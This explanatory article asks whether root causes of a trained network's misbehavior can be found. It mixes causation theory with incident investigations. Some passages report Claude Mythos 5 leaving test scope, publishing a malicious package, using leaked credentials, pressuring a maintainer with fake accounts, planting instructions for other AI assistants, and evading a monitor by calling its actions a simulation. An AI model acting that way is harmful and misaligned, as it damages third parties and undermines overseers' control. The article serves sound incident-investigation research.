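# Whether the root causes of a neural network's learned misbehavior can be established

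## What it means to ask why a trained model misbehaved

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights, which are set by an automatic process called training. Learned behavior is whatever the finished network does because of training rather than because of an instruction a programmer wrote. When learned behavior causes harm, people look for its root cause, meaning the factor that produced the failure and whose removal should prevent it from happening again. Engineers routinely find root causes in software, aircraft and factories. It is still unsettled how often anyone can do so for a trained network, and several incidents in 2026 gave AI companies practical reasons to find out.

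### How training produces behavior

Large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, are trained in roughly three stages. In the first, pretraining, the network processes an enormous body of text in short pieces called tokens. At each point, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The training program measures the error as the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. The error is about 0.7 if that probability was one half, and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. For each weight, the program works out whether a slightly higher or lower value would have reduced the error, then nudges all the weights accordingly. It repeats this process on more text.

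Fine-tuning repeats this arithmetic on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as conversations in which an assistant answers well. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts a task instead of imitating a text. A grader scores the attempt, and the update makes the behavior in high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader may be a person, a set of software tests or another model. The score often covers the whole attempt, so the update also reinforces steps that contributed nothing to the result, or that the designers would have disliked had they seen them.

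The final weights are therefore the starting weights plus the sum of all the nudges. That sum is exact, but the nudges are not separate contributions, because the size and direction of each one depend on the weights at that moment, which depend on the starting weights and every earlier nudge.

The program that runs a finished model is short by comparison, and it mostly multiplies tables of numbers. It runs correctly whether the model behaves well or badly, and two models with the same design differ only in their weights. A programmer who stepped through the code during a harmful act would see every line work as intended. Reading the weights would not help much either, because each one is a single term in a very long calculation and has no meaning of its own that anyone could look up.

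### An ordinary bug, for comparison

In August and September 2025, users of Claude complained that its answers had got worse. Anthropic, which develops Claude, traced the complaints to three overlapping faults in its infrastructure (InfoQ, 2025). A routing error affected 16% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model in its worst hour. A misconfiguration on one group of servers corrupted output from three models for several days. A dormant bug in a compiler, the software that translates programs into machine instructions, interfered with the selection of the next token in a fourth model for almost two weeks. *Model output quality* (2025), a notice on Anthropic's status page, reports that staff identified the root causes and deployed a mitigation for each by September 12.

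These faults were hard to find because the symptoms differed between platforms and the user reports did not point to a single cause. Still, each fault had a specific location, and an engineer could describe it in a sentence. There was also a correct behavior to compare with, since a request should go to the proper server and a compiler should preserve what the program computes. But when misbehavior is learned, the training code may have run exactly as written, with no faulty instruction to find.

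*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes two failures that lie in between. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Its maker, xAI, blamed a change to the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions that precede every conversation. A person can read the prompt and delete the offending line. A month earlier, an update had made OpenAI's GPT-4o model excessively flattering. OpenAI could say only that several changes to its training practices, each of which had looked beneficial, may together have caused the flattery.

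### Two incidents involving Claude Mythos 5

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests. The case that most worried Anthropic involved Claude Mythos 5 in a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model must break into a practice network and retrieve secret data. The prompt described a fictional company and said the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in the test environment, which an outside partner had built, gave it access.

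Mythos 5 reached the real internet by about its 30th action. By the 70th, it had decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that most Python programmers use to install software. It then took more than a thousand actions to get an account. Fifteen outside machines installed the package. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security firms that scan new software. One machine leaked credentials, which the model used to enter that firm's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour. Throughout most of the episode, the model described its surroundings as a simulation in its chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before it acts.

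The other incident took place in July 2026 at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The testers had deliberately switched on internet access, which was their standard practice at the time. In both cases Mythos 5 ran without the safeguards against cyber misuse that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, according to Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues' *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project, created several fake accounts to press the project's maintainer into accepting it, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants with planted instructions. It called the people it was targeting "personas". The institute found that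 no real-world harm resulted, but its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) still classes the incident as serious.

### Four questions inside one "why"

Asking why Mythos 5 did these things raises several questions, which some notation helps to separate. Let *x* be the model's entire input at a given moment, including its instructions, its notes, and the results of its earlier actions. Let *w* be its weights. The model draws its next action *a* at random from a probability distribution determined by *x* and *w* together. The weights result from training on data and rewards *D*, with random choices *s*. Whether the action harms anyone depends on the environment *e*, meaning what the action can affect and who is watching.

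Asking what in the situation triggered the act means holding *w* fixed and varying *x*. Would the same model have gone ahead if its instructions had limited the exercise to named machines, or if it had seen clearer evidence that the internet was real? An investigator with access to the model can test this directly by resampling, which means running the model again from a chosen point in the transcript, often after editing what it has seen. Ezell and colleagues call the possible triggers contextual factors and sort them into the task, the tools and the information available.

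Another approach is to examine the computation inside the network that turned that transcript into that action, without changing *x* or *w*. Ezell and colleagues have a category of cognitive errors, such as misreading a request or deciding badly, which describes the failure by its function. They place these errors closest to the incident but treat them as effects of other factors. Interpretability is the study of the network's internal computations themselves, but it gave Anthropic only weak hints in the package incident.

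The question about training, which concerns *D*, is which data or rewarded behavior produced weights that led the model to act this way in this situation. An answer has to be a counterfactual claim that a model trained differently would have behaved differently. Rerunning the existing model can't show this, because every rerun uses the same weights.

Finally, one can take the action as given and ask about *e*. Anthropic thinks its incidents would not have occurred if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. Monitoring also belongs here, and it shows that the answers to the four questions can depend on one another. When Anthropic later ran one of its monitors over the package transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model's talk of a simulation led it to treat them as permitted. It flagged about half when the chain of thought was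 removed.

"The root cause was a misconfigured network" and "no one has found the root cause" can therefore both be true of the same event. Anthropic's emphasis shifted between the questions. In July 2026 it described the incidents as closer to operational failures and accepted, based on the models' written reasoning, that the models had mistaken real targets for simulated ones. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published at the end of August, blamed operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. By September the company had concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed based on the model's own statements.

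The choice of remedy depends on which question gets answered. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on "model forensics", considers a model that performs a destructive action. If the model was just confused, a simple filter that holds such actions until a user approves them should be enough. A model that was deliberately subverting its developer would work around the filter, and the developer would need stronger and more expensive measures.

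### What the searches found, and what outsiders would need

Anthropic looked for a training origin for only one part of the incident, the biased reasoning by which Mythos 5 kept interpreting evidence in favor of carrying on. It compared its models going back to the Claude 4 series and searched its RL data for similar reasoning. It "could not identify a single root cause" and does not fully understand why the tendency was so severe in Mythos 5.

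AISI's investigators stopped sooner. They found that Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's alignment training may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. They did not test this because they would have needed detailed information about the training process. Without that information, an outside body with full transcripts could closely study what triggered the attacks but could not examine their origin in training.

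METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, had addressed this problem on July 28, 2026, in *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*. The occasion was another case, in which OpenAI models broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* sets out METR's questions in two groups. One group concerns the scope and character of the misbehavior:

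- Which models took part, under what conditions, and with which safeguards active?
- How did the model's reasoning develop over the course of the incident?
- Did it take active steps to deceive people, and did separate copies of it collude?
- Would it have gone further in other circumstances?

The rest concern root cause:

- Can investigators trace the behavior to particular RL training runs that reinforced it?
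- Did it emerge suddenly or unexpectedly?
- Would the developer's planned countermeasures reliably deal with the root causes?

To answer them, METR wants outside researchers to be able to run every model involved and reproduce the behavior in similar situations. They should have complete transcripts or the environments needed to reconstruct events. They should also be able to interview staff and run classifiers over the training data, for instance to count how often similar conduct occurred during training. For the most thorough investigations, METR adds ablations, which are experiments that remove part of the training data and measure what changes. It expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

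Anthropic has since signed an agreement with METR, initially for eight weeks, that covers Anthropic's four incidents. In its summary of the terms, Anthropic promises wide-ranging access, including transcripts and conversations with employees. The summary does not mention ablations, which are the item on METR's list most relevant to the question about training.

### Four ways in which a cause might be out of reach

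In its sentence, Anthropic reports a search that failed. A reader can easily take this to mean that nobody could succeed. That stronger claim has four versions, which need different evidence.

The mildest version of the claim is that investigators could identify the cause, but only at too high a price. This can be checked by estimating what the work would cost. *OpenAI's Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that researchers from the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research used an estimated $400,000 in credits to investigate the Hugging Face incident. Such credits pay for running models, and retraining a large one costs far more. The number of retrainings also grows quickly. With ten suspected causes, removing each in turn takes eleven training runs, including one with everything left in, while testing every combination takes 1,024. Cheaper computing,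 or smaller models that stand in for the large one, could make this version false within a few years.

Alternatively, there is a cause but the evidence cannot single it out, because two or more explanations fit equally well. Anthropic suspects that changes to its RL and alignment training account for the lower rates of biased reasoning in its newer models. But the mix of training data also changed from model to model, as the company points out, so comparing the finished models cannot show which change was responsible. A claim that the cause cannot be identified is relative to the available evidence. New evidence can overturn it, such as a copy of the model saved partway through training or a retraining that changes only one ingredient. If the records are gone, the cause may stay unidentified permanently. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) argues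 that understanding the causes of an incident depends on preserving both technical logs and organizational records, such as design changes and approvals. The paper is about deployed systems, but a developer that deletes its training records prevents the same kind of inquiry.

A stronger claim is that the cause has no short description that people could understand. In one sense, the question about training can always be answered by listing the starting weights, all the data in order and every random choice. But that answer is useless, because it is too long for anyone to read and does not separate what mattered from what did not. A single brief account of what went wrong would refute the claim if someone used it to predict, before retraining, which changes would make the behavior more or less common. Failure to find such an account is much weaker evidence, since the investigators may have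 lacked the right concepts.

Learned misbehavior always has causes in the literal sense, because training is a computation whose inputs, including random choices and hardware rounding errors, determine the final weights. Chance also enters when the model samples each token, which is one reason the same model can misbehave in nine runs and not in 34 others, but the weights and the situation determine the probabilities. People who say there is no cause more often mean that no single factor was responsible, so that removing any one factor would have left the behavior in place. Experiments can test that claim, and one ablation that made the behavior disappear would be strong evidence against it. The result would still depend on what the experimenter counted as one factor, which could be a single document, a whole dataset or the entire RL stage.

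## What counts as a cause when many small influences add up

Defining a single factor requires first defining a cause. Philosophers and computer scientists separate general claims, such as "smoking causes lung cancer", from claims about a single case, such as "David got cancer because he smoked for 30 years". They call causation in a single case actual causation. An investigator who asks why one model attacked one server is looking for actual causes. The term has precise definitions, and since 2024 several research groups have written programs that apply them to neural networks and the machines those networks control.

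### The but-for test and two ways it fails

Under the most familiar test, A is a cause of B if B would not have happened without A. The test goes back to David Hume in 1748, and the philosopher David Lewis built a theory on it in 1973. Courts rely on it, and so does anyone who points out that Mythos 5 could not have published its package from a machine with no internet access.

The test can fail when an outcome has a backup cause. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, discusses two standard examples. In the first, which illustrates overdetermination, an arsonist drops a match in a dry forest and lightning also strikes. Either alone would have burned the forest down, so neither passes the test, although both caused the fire. In the second, which philosophers call preemption, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and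 shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it a moment later, so Suzy's throw fails the test although she plainly broke the bottle.

Suppose two training datasets each contain enough flattering conversations to make a model flatter its users. If an experimenter removes either dataset and retrains the model on the other, it will still flatter users. Removing one dataset at a time is a but-for test, and under that test neither dataset would count as a cause.

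### The modified Halpern–Pearl definition

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a better definition in 2001 and revised it in 2005, and Halpern simplified it in the 2015 paper. The definition applies to a structural causal model, which is a list of variables with equations that show how their values depend on one another. Some variables, called exogenous, get their values from outside the model. Those values are called the context, and the equations use them to determine all the other variables. Intervening on a variable means replacing its equation with a chosen value and recomputing the variables that depend on it.

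Let *X* be one or more variables, *x* their actual values and φ the outcome. Then *X* = *x* is a cause of φ if it meets three conditions:

- AC1: *X* = *x* and φ both actually happened.
- AC2: There is a set *W* of other variables, possibly empty, such that changing *X* to some other values *x*′ while holding *W* at its actual values makes φ false.
- AC3: No smaller part of *X* meets AC1 and AC2.

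AC3 excludes irrelevant factors from a cause. If dropping a match caused a fire, then "dropping a match and sneezing" is not a further cause. AC2 is the main condition. When *W*, the set of facts held fixed, is empty, AC2 is the but-for test, so anything that passes that test is still a cause. Holding some facts fixed allows AC2 to handle preemption.

In the rock-throwing case, a model that records only who threw does not distinguish Suzy's throw from Billy's, so Halpern adds variables for whose rock hit the bottle. Suzy's rock hits if she throws, and Billy's hits if he throws and hers has not hit. In fact, Billy's rock did not hit. If that fact is held fixed and Suzy's throw is removed, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. If Billy's throw is removed instead, the bottle shatters no matter which other facts are held fixed, so his throw is not a cause.

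When a match and lightning start a forest fire and either would have been enough, Halpern counts only the two together as a cause and calls each of them part of a cause. If the fire needed both, each is a cause on its own. OpenAI has said that several training changes may together have made GPT-4o flattering. That account fits either pattern. Undoing any one change would have stopped the flattery if it needed all of them, but OpenAI would have had to undo them all if each was enough.

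Halpern knows of no convincing argument that any definition of causation is the right one and hopes only to show that his is useful. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) tests one of its rivals on Halpern and Pearl's examples and finds that the two definitions give different results in only one. In that example, Halpern's definition counts every vote as a cause, which Halpern agrees is wrong.

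### An 11–0 vote

An election is a clear example of influences adding up. Suppose a candidate needs six of eleven votes to win and gets all eleven. A causal model of this election has a variable for each person's vote and one for whether she wins.

In an 11–0 vote, no single voter is a but-for cause of the candidate's win, because changing one vote leaves her winning 10–1. Holding other votes at their actual values does not change this, since they are all votes for her. She still wins 6–5 if any five votes change but loses 5–6 if six do, so any six voters together meet AC2. They also meet AC3, because no five of them could have changed the result. Any larger set fails AC3 because it contains six voters who are already enough. The causes are exactly the sets of six voters. There are 11!/(6! × 5!) = 462 such sets, and each voter belongs to 252 of them.

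A list of 462 causes is unwieldy and does not show how much any one voter mattered. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) proposes a measure of this. The degree of responsibility of A for B is 1/(*N* + 1), where *N* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before B depended on A. In an 11–0 vote, five other people would have to switch sides before one person's vote became decisive, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. In a 6–5 vote, each of the six voters in the majority has a responsibility of 1. Anyone who is not a cause has a responsibility of 0.

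Chockler and Halpern used the 2001 definition, which lets an investigator imagine other people voting differently, so each of the eleven voters is individually a cause. In the lecture slides *Actual Causality*, Halpern gets the same 1/6 from the 2015 definition by dividing one by the size of the smallest group whose votes would have to change. The slides also report experiments on voting scenarios in which this measure roughly predicted how people assign responsibility in many cases.

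A low number can also come from ignorance, which Chockler and Halpern treat separately as blame. If ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, only one rifle has live bullets, and nobody knows which, then the marksman with the live bullets has responsibility 1 and the other nine have 0. But each has a degree of blame of 1/10, which is his expected responsibility given what he knows. An investigator who says that the cause "could be any of ten datasets" may mean that all ten contributed or that only one did. Better evidence would identify the dataset if only one contributed, but it would not narrow a shared cause to one dataset.

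### From voters to training examples

Now let each voter stand for a training example. Votes for the candidate are examples that push the model toward some behavior, votes against are examples that push it away, and the behavior appears if most examples push toward it. With *a* examples for and *b* against, and an odd total, the smallest change that removes the behavior is to reverse *k* = (*a* − *b* + 1)/2 of the examples in favor, and any *k* of them will do.

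| Examples for and against | Examples in each minimal cause | Number of minimal causes | Responsibility of each example in favor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6–5 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| 8–3 | 3 | 56 | 1/3 |
| 11–0 | 6 | 462 | 1/6 |
| 101–0 | 51 | about 2 × 10²⁹ | 1/51 |
| 1,001–0 | 501 | about 5 × 10²⁹⁹ | 1/501 |

With a thousand examples, the list of causes is too long for anyone to write out, and each entry is an arbitrary half of the data. As the number of examples grows, each one's responsibility shrinks toward zero, though the group remains just as decisive.

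A large number of examples does not by itself make a cause diffuse, because whether each example counts as a but-for cause also depends on how evenly they are split. If 500,001 examples push toward the behavior and 500,000 push away, every example in the majority is a but-for cause with responsibility 1. If a few thousand more push toward it, no single example is a but-for cause, even though the content of the original examples is unchanged.

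What counts as a cause also depends on whether the investigator imagines examples switching sides, as in the table, or being removed, as in an ablation. If the behavior appears whenever the examples for it outnumber those against, then in the 11–0 case one remaining example is enough to produce it, so the experimenter would have to remove all eleven. This gives one minimal cause instead of 462, and each example's responsibility is 1/11.

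Causes are harder to identify in real training than in this picture because examples differ in strength, and the effect of each depends on what the model has already learned. Degree of responsibility handles differences in strength badly because it counts changes and ignores their size. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) gives the example of one voter who controls 1,000 votes and another who controls one. If the first voter can split the 1,000 votes evenly, that single change makes the second voter decisive, so the second voter has a responsibility of 1/2. Influence functions are closer to what an investigator of training data needs, because they estimate how much a model would change if an example had less weight in training.

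Above all, nobody has an equation for the outcome of training. In the election, anyone can work out what six changed votes would do. Finding out what a trained model would have done without some set of documents takes another training run. Because training is partly random, the answer is a probability that the behavior would have been absent, known as the probability of necessity. Searching for causes would be hard even with the equations. Halpern proved that deciding whether a single variable's value is a cause is NP-complete, so no known method can do it in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the causal model.

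### Choosing the variables

All these verdicts depend on which variables the modeler includes, as Halpern's forest fire example shows. In the version where either the match or the lightning was enough to start the fire, a modeler can add a variable for "the match was dropped and there was no lightning". The fire is then defined as happening if there was lightning or if this new variable is true. Because there was lightning, the new variable was false. With it held false, removing the lightning prevents the fire, so the lightning is a cause. Removing the match does not prevent the fire, so the match is not even part of a cause. By symmetry, another modeler could add a variable for lightning without a dropped match and rule out the lightning as a cause. Halpern considers this a feature, because a modeler who adds the first variable is asking only whether the fire was due to lightning. It also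 means that two people who agree on every fact can name different causes because they chose different variables.

A full record of a network does not settle which variables to consider as possible causes. *What caused what?* (Albantakis, Marshall and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of AlphaGo, the network that beat human champions at the board game Go. Its developers could record every weight and every step of a computation and still have no straightforward answer to why it chose a particular move. The variables could be the stones on the board or the network's artificial neurons. For an image classifier, they could be pixels. For a question about training, they could be single documents, whole datasets or the developers' design decisions.

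Many small causes can share a single earlier cause. Suppose the eleven voters all followed a party chair's instructions and would also have followed the opposite instruction. The chair's instruction is a but-for cause of the victory, with responsibility 1, and the 462 sets of six voters are still causes too. Similarly, one decision about what to reward in RL may shape millions of scored attempts, and it could be a root cause of the model's behavior even though no single attempt was.

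In a review of Halpern's book *Actual Causality*, Rosenberg and Glymour describe a gang leader who orders an obedient gang to join in a killing. They all shoot at once, and any one shot would have been enough. Under Halpern's definition, only the higher-level action, the leader's, is a cause. The followers' actions are not even parts of a cause, because changing what the leader does changes what everyone else does. Rosenberg and Glymour accept this result for machines, where the upstream fault is the component to replace, but call it morally intolerable for the gang. Their example suggests that the definition is better suited to repairing a system than to holding someone to account.

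One rule philosophers have suggested for choosing a level comes from James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003). X is a cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y without affecting Y by any route that bypasses X. Pixels, neurons, documents and decisions can all count as causes on this interventionist account, since someone could change any of them. The account does rule out vague candidates such as "the training", which is not a cause of anything until someone says which other training it is being compared with. Anthropic's comparison of its successive models also falls short of this standard, because several things changed at once and none was a clean intervention.

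Under Stephen Yablo's principle of proportionality, from *Mental Causation* (1992), a cause should include what was needed for the effect and leave out what was not. Yablo imagines a pigeon that has been trained to peck at anything red and pecks at a scarlet triangle. The triangle's scarlet color was enough to make the pigeon peck, but its redness is the better candidate for the cause, because the pigeon would have pecked at crimson too. Similarly, a model might misbehave after training on one set of transcripts in which models ignored warnings, and misbehave in the same way if another such set were used instead. The proportionate cause would then be training on ignored warnings, and the particular transcripts would be too specific, as scarlet was.

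Critics object that proportionality can favor causes that are made by joining unrelated conditions. If the pigeon also pecks when someone tickles it, the condition that best fits its pecking is "seeing red or being tickled", which few people would call a single cause. The same problem arises when either of two unrelated datasets could produce a behavior. Researchers working on causal abstraction study when a high-level variable can faithfully represent many low-level ones.

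### Why people still name one cause

In everyday life, people rarely list every cause of an event and instead pick the one that was out of the ordinary. They don't blame oxygen for a forest fire, for example, even though the forest could not have burned without it. Halpern concluded in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008) that there must be more to causality than the structural equations, and later developed a theory of normality with the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock.

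Halpern's slides use a receptionist's pens to show how norms affect judgments of causation. Administrative assistants are allowed to take the pens and professors are not, but in practice both do. One morning an assistant and a professor each take pens, leaving the receptionist with none when an important message comes in. Both acts are but-for causes of the problem, yet most people blame the professor. In the Halpern–Hitchcock theory, each cause has at least one witness, an imagined situation that satisfies AC2, and one cause is better than another if its most normal witness is more normal. A world in which only the assistant takes pens is more normal than one in which only the professor does, so the professor is the better cause.

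"Normal" can mean common, typical, permitted or morally right, and Halpern describes the ranking as subjective, so people can agree about what would have happened under other conditions and still name different causes. In both Mythos 5 incidents, the model needed internet access to reach outside systems, and a model with different weights might have left them alone. In Anthropic's package incident the access was a mistake, so the misconfigured network stands out. At the AI Security Institute the access was deliberate and standard, so the model's conduct stands out. Someone who judges by what careful testers ought to do, rather than by what they usually did, would blame the access both times.

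Rosenberg and Glymour object that taking normality into account makes the definition fail in some cases it had handled correctly. The definition counts Suzy's throw as a cause by considering a world where she does not throw and Billy, a perfect shot, throws and misses. That world is hardly normal, and if the theory excludes it, Suzy's throw is no longer a cause by itself. Halpern answers that the world "does not seem so abnormal", but Rosenberg and Glymour think this reply assumes what the theory needs.

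### Computing causes for neural networks

Several research groups have applied these definitions. Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour (2024), in *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality using Abstraction-Refinement*, looked for the earliest bad decision in a failed run. Their variables are the state of a simulated vehicle and its controller's action at each time step. They collected runs from 47 networks driving a car up a mountain and more than 570 networks landing a spacecraft, and also studied a non-neural autopilot for an F-16 fighter jet. For a given failed run, their program looks for a successful run in which the vehicle was in the same state but the controller chose a different action.

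In one pair of landings, both craft had drifted the same distance to the left of the pad. One fired its left engine and landed safely. The other fired its main engine and missed, and the program identified that decision as the cause. But the successful craft kept making its own choices after firing its left engine, and these may also have contributed to its safe landing. By merging similar states, the program could process 80,000 landing runs in under 250 seconds. A standard logic solver that did not merge states reached its 1,200-second limit at 20,000 runs.

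In *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*, Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) studied a simulated car that a neural network steers around obstacles. They treated the network as a black box and represented each obstacle as a variable, present or absent. For 32 crashes on tracks with 6 to 15 obstacles, they looked for the smallest set of obstacles that would reproduce the crash on an otherwise empty track. The median set had two or three obstacles, even on the most crowded tracks. With 15 obstacles, exhaustive search took a median of 1,152 simulated drives. Ranking the obstacles by estimated responsibility before searching cut this to 399 and found sets just as small.

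They also had to decide what counted as the same failure, because removing an obstacle sometimes made the car crash somewhere else. They counted a crash as the same only if the car hit the same obstacle. Someone investigating a language model faces a similar choice if an edited transcript leads the model to attack a different target.

In *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026) distinguish factors that are enough to reproduce a failure from factors whose removal prevents it. In one of their crashes, obstacles 3, 5 and 6 were enough to reproduce the collision, but so were 1, 5 and 6. Removing obstacle 3 alone therefore did not prevent the crash, but removing 1 and 3 together did. Someone looking for a root cause needs the set whose removal prevents the failure. Yaacov and colleagues searched for such sets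 in two driving simulators with 15 to 19 obstacles per track. Their responsibility-guided method needed 52 to 2,305 simulated drives, depending on the setting, while exhaustive search needed 159 to 3,169.

Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026), in *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, computed every minimal cause of a network's output under the 2015 definition. Their variables are yes-or-no facts about the input, such as whether a loan applicant has high expenses, and equations describe how those facts affect one another. The program finished every test with up to 28 variables within the 180-second limit, but none with 34. Increasing the network's size from 96 hidden units to 8,160 had little effect on the running time.

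They also applied the program to a network that selects households receiving US food assistance to be checked for payment errors. The median selected household had 23 minimal causes. When they treated the input facts as independent, the median rose to 50, and 14.9% of the reported causes were spurious.

All four projects find causes in inputs and events: an obstacle, a fact about an applicant, a controller's action. Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour can identify the moment when a lander went wrong, but not what in its training led it to fire the engine it did. The other projects test a finished network repeatedly without changing its weights. This takes little compute because each counterfactual requires only one simulated drive or one pass through a small network. A program could apply the same definition to 20 design decisions instead of 20 obstacles, but each test would require training a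 model.

### "No single cause" and "no cause"

A behavior can have causes even when an investigation finds no document or dataset to blame. In the 11–0 vote, for example, no single voter caused the result, yet it had 462 causes. According to notes at adambrown.info, the philosopher Alvin Goldman compares an election to a tug-of-war, in which each person who pulls contributes to the result whether or not that pull was decisive.

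An outcome with many causes can still have a short explanation. "Everyone voted for her and six votes were enough" covers all 462 causes and predicts what would have changed the result, because the voters are interchangeable. The number of causes does not show whether training examples can be summarized this way. A similarly short account may exist if the examples fall into a few kinds that act alike. If their effects depend on one another in irregular ways, there might be no summary short enough for a person to use.

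Some of Strobel and colleagues' results come closer to "no cause". Of 115 completed tests, 68.7% had several minimal causes, 13.0% had exactly one and 18.3% had none. In the tests with none, no combination of changes to the input facts moved the network's output by more than the chosen threshold. Even this result depends on which variables are considered, because different weights could still have produced a different output.

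Engineers are used to failures with more than one cause. A fault tree diagrams how component failures combine to bring down a system, and analysts read off its minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that are enough to do so. Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga (2026) show in *Actual causality in fault trees* how these sets give rise to actual causes in Halpern and Pearl's sense.

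Anthropic said it could not identify a single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning. Many weak influences may have added up, two or more factors may each have been enough, or one decision that nobody tested may have been responsible. Removing possible causes one at a time would identify a single responsible decision once someone thought to test it. This method would usually miss the other two cases, which can be detected only by removing possible causes in groups.

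## Replaying an incident with the evidence changed

Causes in the model's input are the easiest to test because testing them requires no new training. After the Mythos 5 incidents, Anthropic and UK AISI both used resampling to find out which information had affected the attacks.

### How a replay works

The investigator picks a decision the model made, such as publishing a malicious package, and cuts the transcript just before it. The remaining transcript is the model's input, *x*, at that moment. The investigator then makes a copy, *x*′, that differs in one respect, such as whether a website's security certificate looks genuine.

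The model continues from each copy many times because random sampling makes the continuations differ. A grader, usually another language model working from written criteria, decides whether each continuation contains the act under investigation, and the investigator compares how often the act occurs from each copy. If the model attacks in 80 of 100 continuations from *x* and in 20 of 100 from *x*′, the edit lowered the probability of an attack by about 60 percentage points. The weights and the rest of the input were identical, so only the edit or chance in the sampling can explain the gap, and taking more samples reduces the role of chance.

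A continuation can be one step long or many. Continuing past the first step requires responses to the model's commands. Running those commands on real systems could repeat the attack, so a second model simulates the responses.

An investigator can copy a model's weights and input exactly, change the evidence in the input, and replay the incident repeatedly. Each replay starts from the same state, with no memory of the others. Nobody can do this with a person. A detective can ask a burglar what would have happened if the door had been locked, and a psychologist can test how other people respond to a locked door. But they can't return the burglar to the moment before the crime, with the same memories and no knowledge of what followed, and lock the door in half of the repetitions.

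### Evidence and reminders in the package incident

Anthropic replayed the package incident from two points. At action 58, Mythos 5 was looking over the infrastructure it could reach and had not yet done anything harmful. At action 67, it was about to commit to its plan. The researchers altered the output the model had just received, or inserted a new one, so that details such as certificates pointed more clearly to the real internet or to a simulation. They then let the model continue for five turns.

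At action 67, the share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88% when it was given evidence that the internet was real. The rate of actions outside the test environment did not change significantly, staying near 45% whether the evidence pointed to reality, pointed to a simulation or was left unchanged. At action 58 the rate was higher, between roughly 74% and 89%, and again the evidence had no clear effect. In one replay the model wrote that it was looking at either the real package index or a very complete simulation, and was "proceeding regardless".

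The experiment shows that this amount of evidence made little difference to Mythos 5's actions. It doesn't show that the model knew the target was real and did not care, because the edits may have changed what the model wrote in passing more than what it would conclude if asked directly. Anthropic ended some replays by asking whether the model's actions might affect real people or systems. The model acknowledged that they might in 17% of replays with realistic evidence, 10% with no edit and 3% with evidence of a simulation, and the error bars on the first two figures overlap. So even with the realistic evidence, it usually denied having any real effect.

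A blunter edit did change the model's behavior. The researchers added one line to the altered output, stating that the machine at the other end was a "live host on the public internet" and not a replica. In those replays the model never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of them it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

Anthropic suspected that Mythos 5 kept going mainly because it had already started. To test this, the researchers inserted a user message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope and that the model must not interact with any others. They varied how many of the model's turns came between this reminder and the point where the replay began. When no turns came between them, the model stopped immediately in 90% of replays. With one turn in between it stopped in 55%, with two in 45% and with three in 40%. Without a reminder it never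 stopped. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and observed the same pattern in the other two incidents it analyzed in depth.

The lower figures are hard to interpret. If the turns after the reminder were copied unchanged from the original transcript, the edit created a history in which the model had received an instruction and carried on anyway. In a live run, the model would first have seen the reminder as the latest message, and in that position it stopped nine times out of ten. Moving the reminder further back also put more of the model's own misconduct after it, so the distance, the misconduct or both could have lowered the figures. Filling the gap with harmless turns would show whether the misconduct mattered or only the distance.

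Anthropic also ran the reverse comparison, keeping the evidence and removing the history. It showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each command's output from the incident on its own, and they judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly reached that conclusion in its reasoning for only about 1% of its actions. Some of the gap arises because the copies had to give a verdict, while the original model ignored the matter in 27% of its actions. But in the other 72%, it described the output as part of the simulation. Having to give a verdict does not explain why the copies reached the opposite conclusion, so the preceding context probably influenced how the model read the evidence.

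### Two other incidents

In another of Anthropic's incidents, an internal research model lost access to its practice target when the machine shut down on schedule. The model went looking for the target, attacked unrelated systems nearby, and stopped after recognizing the name of a real company. When Anthropic replayed up to ten actions from the moment of recognition, the model stopped in only 5.5% of replays, so the transcript alone would have misled readers into concluding that this model stops when it realizes a victim is real. With a fictitious company in place of the real one, it never stopped. The real name therefore contributed to the decision, but it was seldom enough to make the model stop.

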